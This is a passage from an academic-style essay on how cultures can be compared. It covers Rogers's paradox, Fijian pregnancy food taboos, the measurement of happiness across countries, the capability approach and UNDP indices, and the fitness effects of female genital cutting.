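The examples so far concern harmful variants within a culture that is beneficial overall. Rogers asked whether the capacity for culture has to be beneficial at all. He imagined a species called the snerdwump, whose environment has two possible states, each suiting a different behaviour. The following numbers are simpler than his. The right behaviour raises an animal's fitness from 1 to 2, and the wrong one lowers it to 0. Some snerdwumps always work out the right behaviour for themselves, but doing so reduces their fitness by 0.5, to 1.5. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, and the copying itself does not reduce their fitness. Each generation has a 20 percent chance of a disturbance, after which the environment is equally likely to be in either state.

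The first copier does well. Almost everyone it might copy has worked out the right behaviour, which is still right unless there has been a disturbance, so the copier's expected fitness is 1.8. Copying therefore spreads. But as it does so, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. If a share *p* of the population copies and the chance of a disturbance is *u*, a copier's fitness is

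1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

A copier's expected fitness falls to 1 when everyone copies, because nobody is checking the environment and the population is right only half the time. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than those who learn alone. With these numbers, that happens when 75 percent of the population copies, and a quarter of the copiers are doing the wrong thing. Everyone then has an expected fitness of 1.5, the same as the average before any snerdwump copied another.

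So selection can spread social learning through a whole population without raising the population's average fitness, a result now known as Rogers's paradox. It is compatible with the limit that Boyd and Richerson set in 1976, since copiers do no worse than anyone else. But it refutes the broader idea that culture must be beneficial because it evolved. Rogers did not doubt that human culture is adaptive, since it has let people live in habitats far outside those of their primate ancestors. He concluded that his model must have left out something that makes it adaptive. He suggested that people may prefer to copy successful individuals, favour behaviours that work, improve on what they copy, or decide case by case whether to copy or to learn alone.

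Changing the last of these is enough. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, modelled social learners who look at *n* members of the previous generation and copy a useful skill if any of them has it. If none does, they try to learn it alone. Let *q* be the chance of learning the skill alone, *g* the chance that the environment changes and makes the old skill useless, and *D* the benefit of having the skill. Copying saves an amount *C* compared with learning alone, but the ability to copy has a fixed cost, *K*. Social learners do better than individual learners, however many of each there are, if

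[1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*] × (1 − *g*) × [*D*(1 − *q*) + *C*] > *K*.

When copiers are rare, the first two factors give the chance that a copier finds someone skilled and that the skill is still useful. The last bracket is the copier's gain, which comes partly from being more likely to get the skill and partly from losing less fitness in learning it. If people have an even chance of learning the skill alone, can watch three others, face a 10 percent chance of change, and *D* is 1 and *C* is 0.2, the left side is about 0.55, so copying is favored if the ability to copy reduces fitness by less than that. Since the fitness of individual learners does not depend on how many copiers there are, average fitness must rise when copiers replace them.

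More generally, according to *When does selection favor learning from the old?* (2022), culture raises a population's average fitness only if it makes individual learning more accurate or reduces the fitness people lose by doing it. Dividing the population into age groups does not by itself remove the paradox. One strategy that works is "critical social learning", in which people copy first and learn for themselves if the result is unsatisfactory. However, *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) found in simulations that copying other agents' beliefs was maladaptive under some combinations of environment and mental capacity.

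### Food taboos in Fiji

Fijian food taboos seem to be a case where social learning does raise fitness. Joseph and Natalie Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied three villages on Yasawa Island, where people get most of their protein from reef fish. Some of the larger fish carry ciguatera toxins, which come from a microscopic organism and build up along the food chain. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 percent recalled having fish poisoning at least once, with acute symptoms lasting about a week on average. The toxins can also harm a foetus and pass into breast milk.

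The Henrichs asked women which of 17 foods were taboo during pregnancy and breastfeeding. More than 87 percent said that pregnant women must not eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark or sea turtle, the toxic species on the list. Fewer than 5 percent named staples such as yams and cassava. The researchers then used interviews with 75 women about 269 pregnancies to estimate how often the women had had fish poisoning. The rate was 7 percent a year when they were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding. It was about 30 percent lower in the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, at 4.8 percent, and about 60 percent lower during breastfeeding, at 2.7 percent. The rate for pregnancy as a whole was 4.3 percent, but that includes the first three months, when nausea keeps many women away from all fish.

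This is good evidence that the taboos target the right foods, but weaker evidence that they cause the fall in poisonings. Almost all the women said they kept the main taboos, so the study had no comparison group of women who didn't, and Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that women may be safer at these times for other reasons. Fewer poisonings plausibly mean more surviving children, but that is also an inference.

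Most women had learned the taboos from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, but almost a third mentioned other elders and nearly a quarter mentioned *yalewa vuku*, or wise women. When villagers named the wise women they knew, one woman received 60 nominations, nearly twice as many as the next. In the earlier model, a maladaptive trait can spread because of influential teachers. In Fiji such teachers seem to do good, probably because villagers tend to choose older women who know a lot about medicinal plants.

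The system also produces mistaken taboos. About a fifth of the women said that pork was taboo, and some avoided freshwater eels, which are not toxic. The Henrichs suspect that the women who avoided freshwater eels had generalised from moray eels. These women agreed with the majority about the other foods 87 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for everyone else, which suggests that they had been taught less consistently. Boyd and Richerson describe such errors as a drawback of learning from others, and in this case the errors do little harm.

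*Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites many studies from Asia and Africa in which taboos on foods such as milk, eggs and fruit contribute to malnutrition in pregnancy. In fishing households in the Komodo District of Indonesia, *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* found that breastfeeding women avoided parrotfish and rabbitfish, and that mothers withheld fish from infants and young children for fear of allergies and upset stomachs. Women there learn the taboos from their mothers, so vertical transmission, from parent to child, does not guarantee that a custom is useful. The reasons people give for a taboo also don't establish whether it works. Fishers in Madagascar associate moray eels with witchcraft, but *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar* suggests that taboos with supernatural explanations may still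 protect mothers from real dangers.

### Genetic fitness as a standard

The main advantage of genetic fitness as a standard is that researchers can count descendants without first agreeing on what makes a life good. Fitness also helps explain behaviour. Rogers cites a study of the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, whose choice of prey matched the predictions of a simple evolutionary model that ignored culture. He suggests the model succeeded because food supplies change too fast for tradition to be much help, so foragers have to judge for themselves. He expects such models to explain hunting techniques poorly, because people can learn these from others far more easily than by trial and error.

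But a comparison of descendants can depend on how many generations are counted. Someone with two well-provided children might have more great-grandchildren than someone with six poor ones. Colleran asks how many generations researchers should follow and what justifies looking beyond the first. Whether small families are maladaptive depends largely on the answer. Whether a practice is maladaptive also depends on the environment. Boyd and Richerson report that Arctic hunters built kayaks for at least 80 generations because they needed a fast boat to get close to seals. Firearms then let them hunt from umiaks, larger open boats that were slower but more stable and more widely useful, so building kayaks became a worse choice.

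We can't infer that a custom is good for people from the fact that it raises their fitness. That would require assuming that having more descendants is good for a person, and evolutionary theory gives no reason to believe this. In a village where nobody would marry a girl with natural feet, binding a girl's feet raised her fitness but also crippled her. A monk's vow of celibacy may leave him with no descendants and still give him the life he wanted.

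Fitness and welfare often go together, since hunger, injury and disease reduce both, so low fitness is a useful warning sign of poor welfare. But fish poisoning is bad for a Fijian woman even if it doesn't affect how many children she raises, and researchers can count poisonings directly.

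## Can cultures be compared by how happy their members are?

Counting descendants leaves out how life feels to the people living it. The simplest way to measure their subjective well-being is to ask them, and survey companies now do so in most countries.

### Three ways of asking

The best-known measure is the Cantril ladder. An interviewer asks people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and to say which step they stand on now. Other surveys ask how satisfied people are with their lives. Both questions call for a judgement about life as a whole, so researchers group them as life evaluations.

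The polling company Gallup also asks people whether they felt certain emotions during much of the previous day. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the latest World Happiness Report, combines the yes-or-no answers into a positive score for laughter, enjoyment and learning something interesting, and a negative score for worry, sadness and anger.

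A third approach is to sample feelings during the day. In experience sampling, researchers prompt people at intervals to record how they feel at that moment. In the day reconstruction method, people go back over the previous day activity by activity and rate how they felt during each. Both methods rely less on general impressions than the other questions do, but they require much more from participants.

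People's feelings can differ from how they evaluate their lives. A medical student may worry about an exam all day and still think her life is going well. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by life evaluations because these are more stable, vary more between countries and better reflect people's circumstances, while emotions depend heavily on what happened that day. This makes sense for judging governments. But much of what a culture does for people comes through everyday habits, such as eating together, so feelings may deserve more weight in judging cultures than they get in these rankings.

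### Who comes first

The latest ranking averages ladder scores from 2023 to 2025 for 147 countries, with about 1,000 people interviewed in a typical country each year. Finland comes first with 7.76, followed by Iceland and Denmark with 7.54 and Costa Rica with 7.44. The United States is 23rd with 6.82, Japan 61st with 6.13 and India 116th with 4.54. Afghanistan is last with 1.45, almost two points below the next country. Exact positions in the middle of the table mean little, because sampling error alone could put Japan anywhere from 49th to 72nd.

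The Global Flourishing Study ranked countries very differently. It surveyed more than 200,000 people (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health) and combined their answers about several parts of life, such as health, relationships and finances, into one score. Indonesia came first, followed by Israel and the Philippines (Mikhail, 2025, *Indonesia is the country where people flourish the most*). When the researchers left out the financial questions, Mexico came second to Indonesia (Harvard Gazette, 2025, *More proof that money isn't everything*). The study covered only 22 countries and Hong Kong, but that doesn't explain why Indonesia ranked so much higher than on the ladder, where it is 87th, well below Israel, Mexico and the Philippines.

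Helliwell and colleagues reject combined scores of this kind because researchers have to decide what goes into them. They prefer to let people judge their own lives by whatever matters to them. But the wording of a single question also affects the result. Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024), in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, compared Gallup's ladder scores with answers to the life satisfaction question in the World Values Survey, another international poll. Richer countries scored much higher on the ladder, but national income had no significant relationship with life satisfaction. Part of the difference may arise because the World Values Survey covers only 40 percent of Gallup's countries. It may also arise because a picture of a ladder makes people think about money and rank.

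### High scores without much money

Galbraith and colleagues surveyed 2,966 people who took little part in the money economy, at 19 rural sites in 18 countries. Many were Indigenous, and all the communities depended heavily on farming, herding, fishing or foraging. Only 64 percent of the households received any cash during the study. Interviewers asked people in the local language to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10.

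Satisfaction averaged 6.8 across the sites, although most had estimated cash incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Four sites averaged above 8: farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala (8.6), people living along the Juruá River in Brazil (8.4), the Guaraní of Amambay in Paraguay (8.2) and the Mapuche-Pehuenche in Chile (8.1). In the 2022 World Happiness Report, only countries with an annual output above $40,000 per person averaged more than 7. Satisfaction was lower at other sites, averaging 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, and 5.2 among the Bassari of Senegal.

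These figures look less dramatic after adjusting for which question was asked. Life satisfaction scores in the latest World Values Survey averaged a full point higher than ladder scores for the same countries. Subtracting a point from the village scores gives an overall average of 5.8, with the top four sites between 7.1 and 7.6. Those scores are still very high for such poor communities, but one point may be too small a correction, because earlier comparisons found a wider gap between the two questions in poor countries.

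The sample also has limits. The project chose its sites to study local knowledge of climate change, so they don't represent small-scale societies in general. Two of the four highest averages come from samples of 70 and 74 people. Interviewers spoke to heads of household, meaning people with authority over the household's work and resources, so they may have missed those with the least say at home.

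Household wealth explained only about 5 percent of the differences in satisfaction between individuals, while a model that also included their village explained 35 percent. People in the same village evidently shared something that affected their answers more than wealth did. It may have been their culture, but they also shared land, health risks and neighbours. They usually had the same interviewing team too, because a single research partner collected the data at each site.

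Results from other studies are mixed. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites earlier reports of high well-being among Inuit, Maasai and Amish people, but *Happy just because* found satisfaction only slightly above neutral in three Indigenous societies. At face value, the evidence shows that people can be very satisfied with little money. It doesn't show that small-scale societies usually make people happy, or that their customs are the reason when they do.

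### Separating culture from circumstances

Finns differ from Guatemalan farmers in their climate, government and health care as well as their culture. One way to isolate culture is to estimate how much measurable conditions contribute to happiness and see what remains. The World Happiness Report uses six conditions to help explain its scores: income, healthy life expectancy, social support, freedom, generosity and corruption. The remainder could reflect culture or anything else the model leaves out. Adjusting for generosity and social support can also remove some of culture's effect, because whether people give to strangers or look after their cousins is partly a matter of custom.

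Migrants offer a better test, because they grew up in one country and live in another. The economist Claudia Senik used them in *The French Unhappiness Puzzle* (2011) to investigate why the French are less happy than their wealth predicts. She analysed about 65,000 answers from 13 European countries to the question "How happy are you?" After allowing for income, age, work and family status, she found that living in France lowered happiness by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

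Senik divides this gap into three parts. Circumstances are the conditions that everyone in France faces. Mentality is what people absorb at school and in other institutions when young. Culture, in her narrower sense of the word, is what families pass down over generations. She then assumes that

- first-generation immigrants face French circumstances only,
- their children, born in France, also acquire the French mentality,
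- natives have both of these and French culture as well.

First-generation immigrants in France were about as happy as immigrants elsewhere in Europe, but the second generation and the natives were less happy than their counterparts. From these comparisons, Senik attributed 80 percent of the otherwise unexplained French gap to mentality and culture, which both count as culture in the wider sense of what people learn from one another. In the later journal version, Senik attributes only "the best part" of the gap to them. In Germany and Portugal, by contrast, circumstances explained much of the lower happiness.

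The result depends on all three groups experiencing France in the same way. Discrimination could affect immigrants' children more than their parents, for instance, and Senik acknowledges that her estimate of culture may include the effect of discrimination. People who choose to migrate to France may also differ from those who choose Sweden. The second-generation sample has only 1,339 people across all 13 countries.

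Evidence from schooling is also hard to interpret, because a cultural explanation and an institutional one predict the same result. First-generation immigrants who had attended French schools by the age of ten were less happy than those who had not. They may have learned a gloomy outlook there, which would be a cultural effect, or the schools may have treated them badly, with lasting effects on their happiness.

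Studying French emigrants removes the effect of living in France today. Senik found that French people living elsewhere in Europe reported being about 0.11 points less happy than other European migrants. They seem to bring this difference with them, though it may reflect a habit of giving low ratings rather than unhappiness. Senik therefore looked at answers to Gallup's questions about emotions. Among the European countries she compared, people in France reported the most negative feelings, mainly because so many reported anger. This makes a habit of giving low ratings a less likely explanation, but cultures may also differ in how readily people admit to anger.

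### Does a 7 mean the same everywhere?

Translation is the most obvious obstacle to comparing scores, since words for "happy" and "satisfied" may have no exact equivalents in other languages. Senik tested this by comparing people who speak different languages in the same country. French speakers were less happy than Dutch speakers in Belgium, but as happy as German speakers in Switzerland and happier than English speakers in Canada. The French language is therefore unlikely to explain unhappiness in France, though this doesn't show that translations work equally well between languages such as Finnish and Hausa.

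In the small-scale societies, interviewers sometimes had to explain the question. At four sites they gave examples of what might make a life satisfying or unsatisfying, such as good or bad health, and the average score there was 5.8, compared with 7.1 elsewhere. Galbraith and colleagues found the difference was not statistically significant and saw no evidence that the wording had produced the high scores. But with only four sites in one group, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

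People also use number scales differently. At the site in Kumbungu, Ghana, the average answer was 5.5 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary, was only 0.5, so almost all of the 174 people must have answered 5 or 6. At Vavatenina in Madagascar, the average was 5.3 but the standard deviation was 3.7, which means many answers were far from the middle. Lives in Kumbungu may be that similar, or people there may avoid extreme answers.

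Some researchers try to correct for such habits with anchoring vignettes. They describe an imaginary person's life and ask people in several countries to rate it. If the Dutch rate the same life higher than Americans do, the researchers adjust the scores people in each group gave their own lives. Senik cites two studies, one of Dutch and American people and one of ten European countries, in which this correction reversed the countries' order. She doubts that it removes only error, because people who rate the imaginary life lower might really be less happy living it. In that case, the correction would remove part of the cultural difference researchers want to measure.

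Cultures may also differ in which feelings they consider good. Gallup's positive score is higher for people who laughed or learned something interesting, so people who prefer quiet days could score low after a day that went exactly as they wished. *Happy just because* warns that cultures shape how people express happiness, so researchers risk imposing Western concepts on everyone else.

People may also adapt to hardship and come to rate a bad situation as tolerable, as some of the women with bound feet may have done. But adaptation has limits. Afghanistan, Lebanon and Yemen are among the eight countries whose ladder scores have fallen by more than a point since 2006–2010, so people there have plainly not got used to their hardship.

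### When answers give only an order

Even if everyone understood the words in the same way, there would be a problem with averaging their answers. "Very happy" is better than "pretty happy", but nobody knows how much better. Suppose 100 people in each of two towns answer a question with three options:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if the answers count as 0, 1, 2 | Average if they count as 0, 1, 3 |
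|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 10 | 70 | 20 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Town B | 30 | 35 | 35 | 1.05 | 1.40 |

Town A is happier on average if the steps are equal, but Town B is happier if the upper step is twice as large as the lower one. The answers alone don't show which assumption is correct.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that the problem goes further, because each answer covers a range of feelings. The "pretty happy" people in one town may all be close to "very happy", and those in the other close to "not too happy". With three answers to choose from, we can be sure town A is happier on average than town B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. Bond and Lang looked for countries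 that could be ranked this way in the 2010–2014 World Values Survey, which offered four answers. None of the 1,300 people surveyed in Malaysia said they were "not at all happy", but people in every other country used all four answers, so Bond and Lang could not rank any two countries without further assumptions.

Researchers commonly assume that happiness in each country follows a bell curve. Let the averages on this assumption be *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂. Replacing each person's happiness, *h*, with *e*^(*ch*) keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the upper end of the scale, and a larger *c* stretches it more. If country 1 has the higher average and the smaller standard deviation, country 2 overtakes it when

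*c* > 2(*m*₁ − *m*₂) / (*s*₂² − *s*₁²).

If two countries have average happiness of 1.2 and 1.0, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.0, their order reverses when *c* is above about 1.1. At that point, happiness in both countries would still be less skewed than US incomes. If the happier country instead has the larger standard deviation, stretching the lower end of the scale can reverse the order.

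Bond and Lang applied this to 59 countries. Nigeria ranked fifth when they assumed happiness followed a bell curve. It came first when they stretched the upper end until happiness in the average country was as skewed as American wealth, and last when they stretched the lower end by the same amount. Mexico and Uzbekistan moved less, staying in the top eight throughout.

The choice is partly ethical. Stretching the lower end of the happiness scale in effect gives more weight to the least happy people, and stretching the upper end does the same for the happiest. Someone who asks whether Nigerian culture makes people happy therefore has to decide how much one person's joy can make up for another's misery, which can't be determined from a survey.

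### Do the answers predict what people do?

The main reply to this scepticism is that people act on the feelings they report. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people over time in Germany, Britain and Australia. People who rated their jobs or marriages lower were more likely to leave them later. Those who gave their job 6 out of 7 had only a 10 percent chance of quitting, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*. The relationship between scores and later actions was nearly linear in all three countries.

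A straight line is evidence against a very uneven scale. If the step from 6 to 7 were many times larger than the step from 2 to 3, we might expect it to change the chance of quitting much more. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the chance of quitting may not rise evenly with unhappiness. But a scale can be useful even if its steps are only roughly equal. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close the answers come to equal steps, instead of treating them as exact quantities or mere rankings.

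However, equal steps on each person's scale are not enough to compare cultures, because different people may still use different scales. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* treats these as separate questions, and Kaiser and Oswald's results mostly bear on whether the steps are equal. A German who rates her job 3 may be more likely to quit than one who rates hers 6, but this doesn't establish that a German 6 feels the same as a Nigerian 6. Kaiser told Oxford Sparks, in *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, that nobody knew whether the results would hold in low- and middle-income countries. In every case they could test, Bond and Lang rejected the assumption that groups report happiness in the same way, although their tests also had to assume a particular family of curves.

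### Large gaps and changes over time

Large gaps between countries can be meaningful despite much of this uncertainty. Finland's average of 7.76 on the ladder means that more than 60 percent of Finns answered 5 or higher, while Afghanistan's average of 1.45 means that fewer than 30 percent of Afghans did. Differences in how people use the scale would have to be enormous to account for a gap that large. We can't be as confident about a difference of a tenth of a point between two countries.

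The largest gaps are often the least informative about culture. War and poverty, rather than Afghan customs, could explain much of Afghanistan's score. The French gap looks more cultural, but it is only 0.23 points, and a habit of giving low ratings could produce a gap that small. So the scores are better evidence that people in a country are doing badly than that their culture is to blame.

Comparing a country with its own past avoids part of the problem. If Serbs always rate their lives half a point too low, the error cancels out. Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, ladder scores rose significantly in 79 of 136 countries and fell in 41. Serbia, Bulgaria and Latvia each gained at least a full point, according to Gallup's *Happiness Rankings Show Stability and Change*. Over the same period, the average for people under 25 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fell by 0.86 points.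 Changes this large are unlikely to come from reporting habits alone, but those habits can change too. Using European data from 1983 to 2002, Bond and Lang rejected the assumption that people within a country kept the same standards from year to year.

The choice of measure still matters when we look at trends. Life evaluations have risen in most countries, but *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) reports that negative emotions are becoming more common in every region of the world. A culture could therefore be improving by one measure of happiness and getting worse by another.

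Happiness scores are most useful for judging a single practice, when researchers can compare the same people with and without it. Helliwell and colleagues describe a study in which people were happier during a month without Facebook, yet still wanted a significant sum to stay off it for another month. This kind of comparison works even if Finns and Nigerians mean different things by a score of 7. Its limitation, as with foot-binding, is that giving up a custom while everyone else keeps it may feel very different from everyone giving it up together.

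## Can cultures be compared by what they let people do and be?

A woman whose family never let her learn to read may still rate her life 8 out of 10. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen accepted that people can give such ratings sincerely, but he thought a judgement of how well she lives should also consider that she can't read. In a 1979 lecture he proposed judging lives by people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do and be things they have reason to value.

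### Sen's case against income and satisfaction

The most common alternative to asking people how they feel is to look at their income. Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives his example of a bicycle, which helps most people get around but not a person without legs. Even if she enjoys having the bicycle, she can't use it for transport.

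Culture also affects what people can do with their resources. In a town where neighbours shame women who cycle, a woman with a bicycle, healthy legs and a good road may still have to walk. Custom can raise the income people need for an ordinary life. Sen often cited Adam Smith, who observed in the eighteenth century that an English labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen.

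Sen distrusts satisfaction as a measure because people can get used to deprivation, but he still counts feeling happy as a valuable achievement, like being well nourished or having shelter. He calls these achievements functionings and distinguishes them from the capability to achieve them.

A person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally malnourished, but the person who fasts could eat. Many customs involve giving something up, so this distinction matters for judging cultures. A religious fast by adults who are free to break it is very different from a food taboo that a hungry girl has to obey.

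More options do not always mean more capability. A tenth brand of washing powder adds very little. Ridding a region of malaria adds no options, since people can no longer live there with the disease, but Sen counts it as a gain because the lives open to them are better.

### Which opportunities matter?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* describes the approach as a flexible framework rather than a precise theory of well-being, so anyone who uses it has to decide which capabilities to count. Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, lists ten:

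- living a life of normal length,
- bodily health,
- bodily integrity, which includes safety from violence and choice about sex and reproduction,
- using the senses, imagination and thought,
- emotional attachment to other people and things,
- practical reason, or forming one's own idea of a good life and planning for it,
- living with others on terms of mutual respect,
- living with concern for animals, plants and nature,
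- play,
- control over one's surroundings, through political participation, property and work.

Nussbaum argues that human dignity requires governments to guarantee everyone a minimum of each central capability. Plenty of one does not make up for too little of another, so good schools can't compensate a woman for violence at home. Each country would set its own minimums.

Sen declines to give a fixed list. He thinks the people concerned should choose what to include through public discussion and democratic procedures, although he expects easy agreement on a few basics, such as food, shelter, health and education.

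Nussbaum's list resembles other philosophers' objective lists, but those name goods rather than opportunities to have them. Derek Parfit described the objective-list theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and his examples of possible goods include knowledge, the development of one's abilities, and having children and being a good parent. John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), named seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Suppose a woman could have children but decides not to. If parenthood is on an objective list, her life lacks one of the goods, but by a capability standard she has lost nothing, because she had the opportunity.

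The two standards can also give different results for whole societies. If a country has excellent free libraries that nobody visits, it will score worse on an objective list that includes knowledge, but it may not on a capability standard. Objective lists are easier to apply in one respect, because researchers can observe who reads. To measure the capability, they have to work out who could have read but chose not to.

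### What a development index hides

The best-known attempt to measure capabilities is the Human Development Index of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain how it combines health, education and income. Each measure gets a score from 0 to 1:

score = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

For life expectancy, the minimum is 20 years and the maximum is 85, so a country with a life expectancy of 78.5 scores 0.9. The education score is the average of two others, one for the years of schooling that children can expect (out of 18) and one for the years that adults have had (out of 15). If these are 12.6 and 7.5, the country scores 0.6. For income, UNDP applies the formula to logarithms, because an extra dollar expands a poor person's opportunities more than a rich person's. The limits are $100 and $75,000 per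 person, so about $20,000 gives a score of 0.8. The index is the geometric mean of the three scores:

(0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8)^(1/3) ≈ 0.76

UNDP classes scores from 0.700 to 0.799 as high human development. An ordinary average would be slightly higher, at 0.77, because a geometric mean gives a lower result when scores are uneven.

These are all averages of outcomes. A country where teenagers leave school because they prefer to work gets the same education score as one where they leave because there is no school. Averages also don't show who goes without. Nepal's index for 2023 was 0.622, but UNDP's adjustment for inequality lowers it by almost 30 percent, to 0.437. Even the adjusted figure doesn't show whether the same people lack health, schooling and income. A country where one caste has all three problems can get the same score as a country where three different groups have one each.

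UNDP also calculates the index separately for women and men. In Ecuador the results are almost identical, at 0.776 for women and 0.777 for men. Women earn about a fifth less by UNDP's estimate, but their better scores for health and schooling nearly cancel this out. Neither figure includes violence, housework or who makes family decisions, the areas where customs about men and women matter most.

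Changes in the index may have little to do with culture. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) found that the world's score rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* lists conflict, food insecurity and a volatile climate among the causes of the poor recovery. The 2026 report also introduces a measure of people's relationship with nature, one of the items on Nussbaum's list. On this measure, countries with low human development score 0.62 and those with very high human development score 0.61. People in poorer countries tend to live closer to nature, while richer countries offer more public open space and protect habitats better, so the similar scores conceal different ways of life.

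### Measuring norms directly

UNDP also measures people's beliefs about women, in its Gender Social Norms Index. The newest edition, *Breaking Down Gender Biases* (2023), uses answers to seven World Values Survey questions from 2010–2014 or 2017–2022. It covers 80 countries and territories with 85 percent of the world's population.

| Statement or question | Answer counted as biased | Share of people |
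|---|---|---|
| Men make better political leaders | Agree | 49% |
| Equal rights for women are essential to democracy | 0 to 7 out of 10 | 27% |
| University matters more for men | Agree | 28% |
| Men should have more right to a job | Agree | 46% |
| Men make better business executives | Agree | 43% |
| Can a man be justified in beating his wife? | Anything except "never" | 25% |
| Can abortion be justified? | "Never" | 58% |

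Nearly 90 percent of people gave at least one biased answer, but this figure depends heavily on which answers UNDP counts as biased. A Catholic who opposes all abortion but supports women's equality on the other six questions counts as biased, and so does someone who rates equal rights 7 out of 10 in importance to democracy. UNDP's *A Decade of Stagnation* (2023) reports that 25 percent of people believe a man is justified in beating his wife, but that includes anyone who chose 2 on a scale where 1 means "never" and 10 means "always". The answers to individual questions are more informative than the total.

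In the 38 countries with data from both periods, the share of people with at least one bias fell from 86.9 to 84.6 percent. The share with no bias rose in 27 of these countries, with the largest rise in Germany. It fell most in Chile and South Korea.

The index may help explain why education does not always give women the opportunities it gives men. In 59 countries women are now better educated than men, but the average income gap in those countries is still 39 percent. UNDP found that income gaps are more closely related to its norms index than to gaps in schooling. In the most biased quarter of countries, women spend over six times as long as men on housework and care, compared with about twice as long in the least biased quarter. These are correlations, and beliefs may follow circumstances as well as shape them. Where few women run companies, for instance, people may conclude that men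 are better at running them.

People's beliefs can also differ from what they think others expect of them. In Saudi Arabia, most married men privately support women working outside the home but underestimate how many other men agree. A survey of private beliefs could therefore make a culture look more permissive than it is for a woman looking for a job.

### Female genital cutting

Female genital cutting is the partial or total removal of a girl's or woman's external genitals, or another injury to them, for non-medical reasons. *Female Genital Cutting* (2022) puts the number of living women who have undergone it at 200 to 300 million, with 3 million more girls at risk each year. The World Health Organization distinguishes four types:

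- type I removes part or all of the clitoris or, rarely, only the fold of skin around it,
- type II also removes the labia minora and sometimes the labia majora,
- type III narrows the vaginal opening by cutting and joining the labia,
- type IV covers other injuries, such as pricking or scraping.

The harm depends on the type of cutting. In *Evolutionary Approaches to Population Health*, Lawson and Gibson (2024) list chronic pain, repeated infections, complications in childbirth, fatal bleeding, and sexual and psychological harm. A World Health Organization study published in 2006 followed 28,393 women who gave birth at 28 obstetric centres in six African countries. Babies of women with type I were 15 percent more likely to die around birth than babies of uncut women, compared with 32 percent for type II and 55 percent for type III. The difference for type I could have been due to chance.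 The study left out births at home, where complications may be more dangerous.

Supporters of female genital cutting give several reasons for it. *Analysing Normative Influences on the Prevalence of Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting*, a study of girls in Senegal, mentions social acceptance, cleanliness, better marriage prospects, virginity and fidelity. *Beyond the Sociocultural Rhetoric* draws on interviews in Conakry, the capital of Guinea, with 58 people who had abandoned cutting or who still practised it but supported giving it up. It found that Guineans for and against cutting held the same values about women's sexual conduct and family honour. Opponents said that cutting did not stop women having sex outside marriage, and that it could damage marriages and make it harder to have children.

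Survey data support doubts that female genital cutting keeps women faithful. Lawson and Gibson report that, among more than 70,000 West African women, cutting was not associated with less sex outside a woman's main relationship. Cut women did marry younger, so the belief that cutting improves marriage prospects may be better founded.

### When cutting goes with more children

In 2017 Janet Howard and Mhairi Gibson examined whether female genital cutting might persist because it raises genetic fitness. They used existing health surveys from 47 ethnic groups in five West African countries, and measured fitness by the number of a woman's children still alive when she was 40. Cut women had more surviving children than uncut women in groups where cutting was common, but fewer in groups where it was rare.

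The result suggests that conforming to the local norm brings an advantage, whether the norm is to cut or not to cut. In WNYC's *Study*, Howard suggests that where cutting is normal, it gives women status, support from other women and better chances of marriage. Lawson and Gibson suggest that where cutting is rare, uncut women may have easier access to schools and health care. In *Fitness consequences of a socially learned behaviour*, Howard and Gibson (2017) worried that people would misread "fitness" as health, and hoped that their findings would help campaigns to end the practice.

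The data can't establish that cutting caused the difference. Uncut women in a group where nearly everyone is cut may differ from the others in schooling or religion in ways that also affect how many children they have. As The Conversation's *Claims female genital mutilation can have evolutionary benefits are unproven* points out, people in the five countries typically practise types I and II, so the result may not hold for type III.

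A comparison of women at 40 also leaves out those who died earlier. Suppose cut women who reach 40 have 5 percent more surviving children, and that cutting kills a share *d* of girls before they can have any. Cutting then raises a girl's expected number of surviving children only if

(1 − *d*) × 1.05 > 1.

With these invented numbers, a death rate of just under 5 percent would cancel the advantage. A study of survivors alone can therefore make a dangerous practice look better for fitness than it is.

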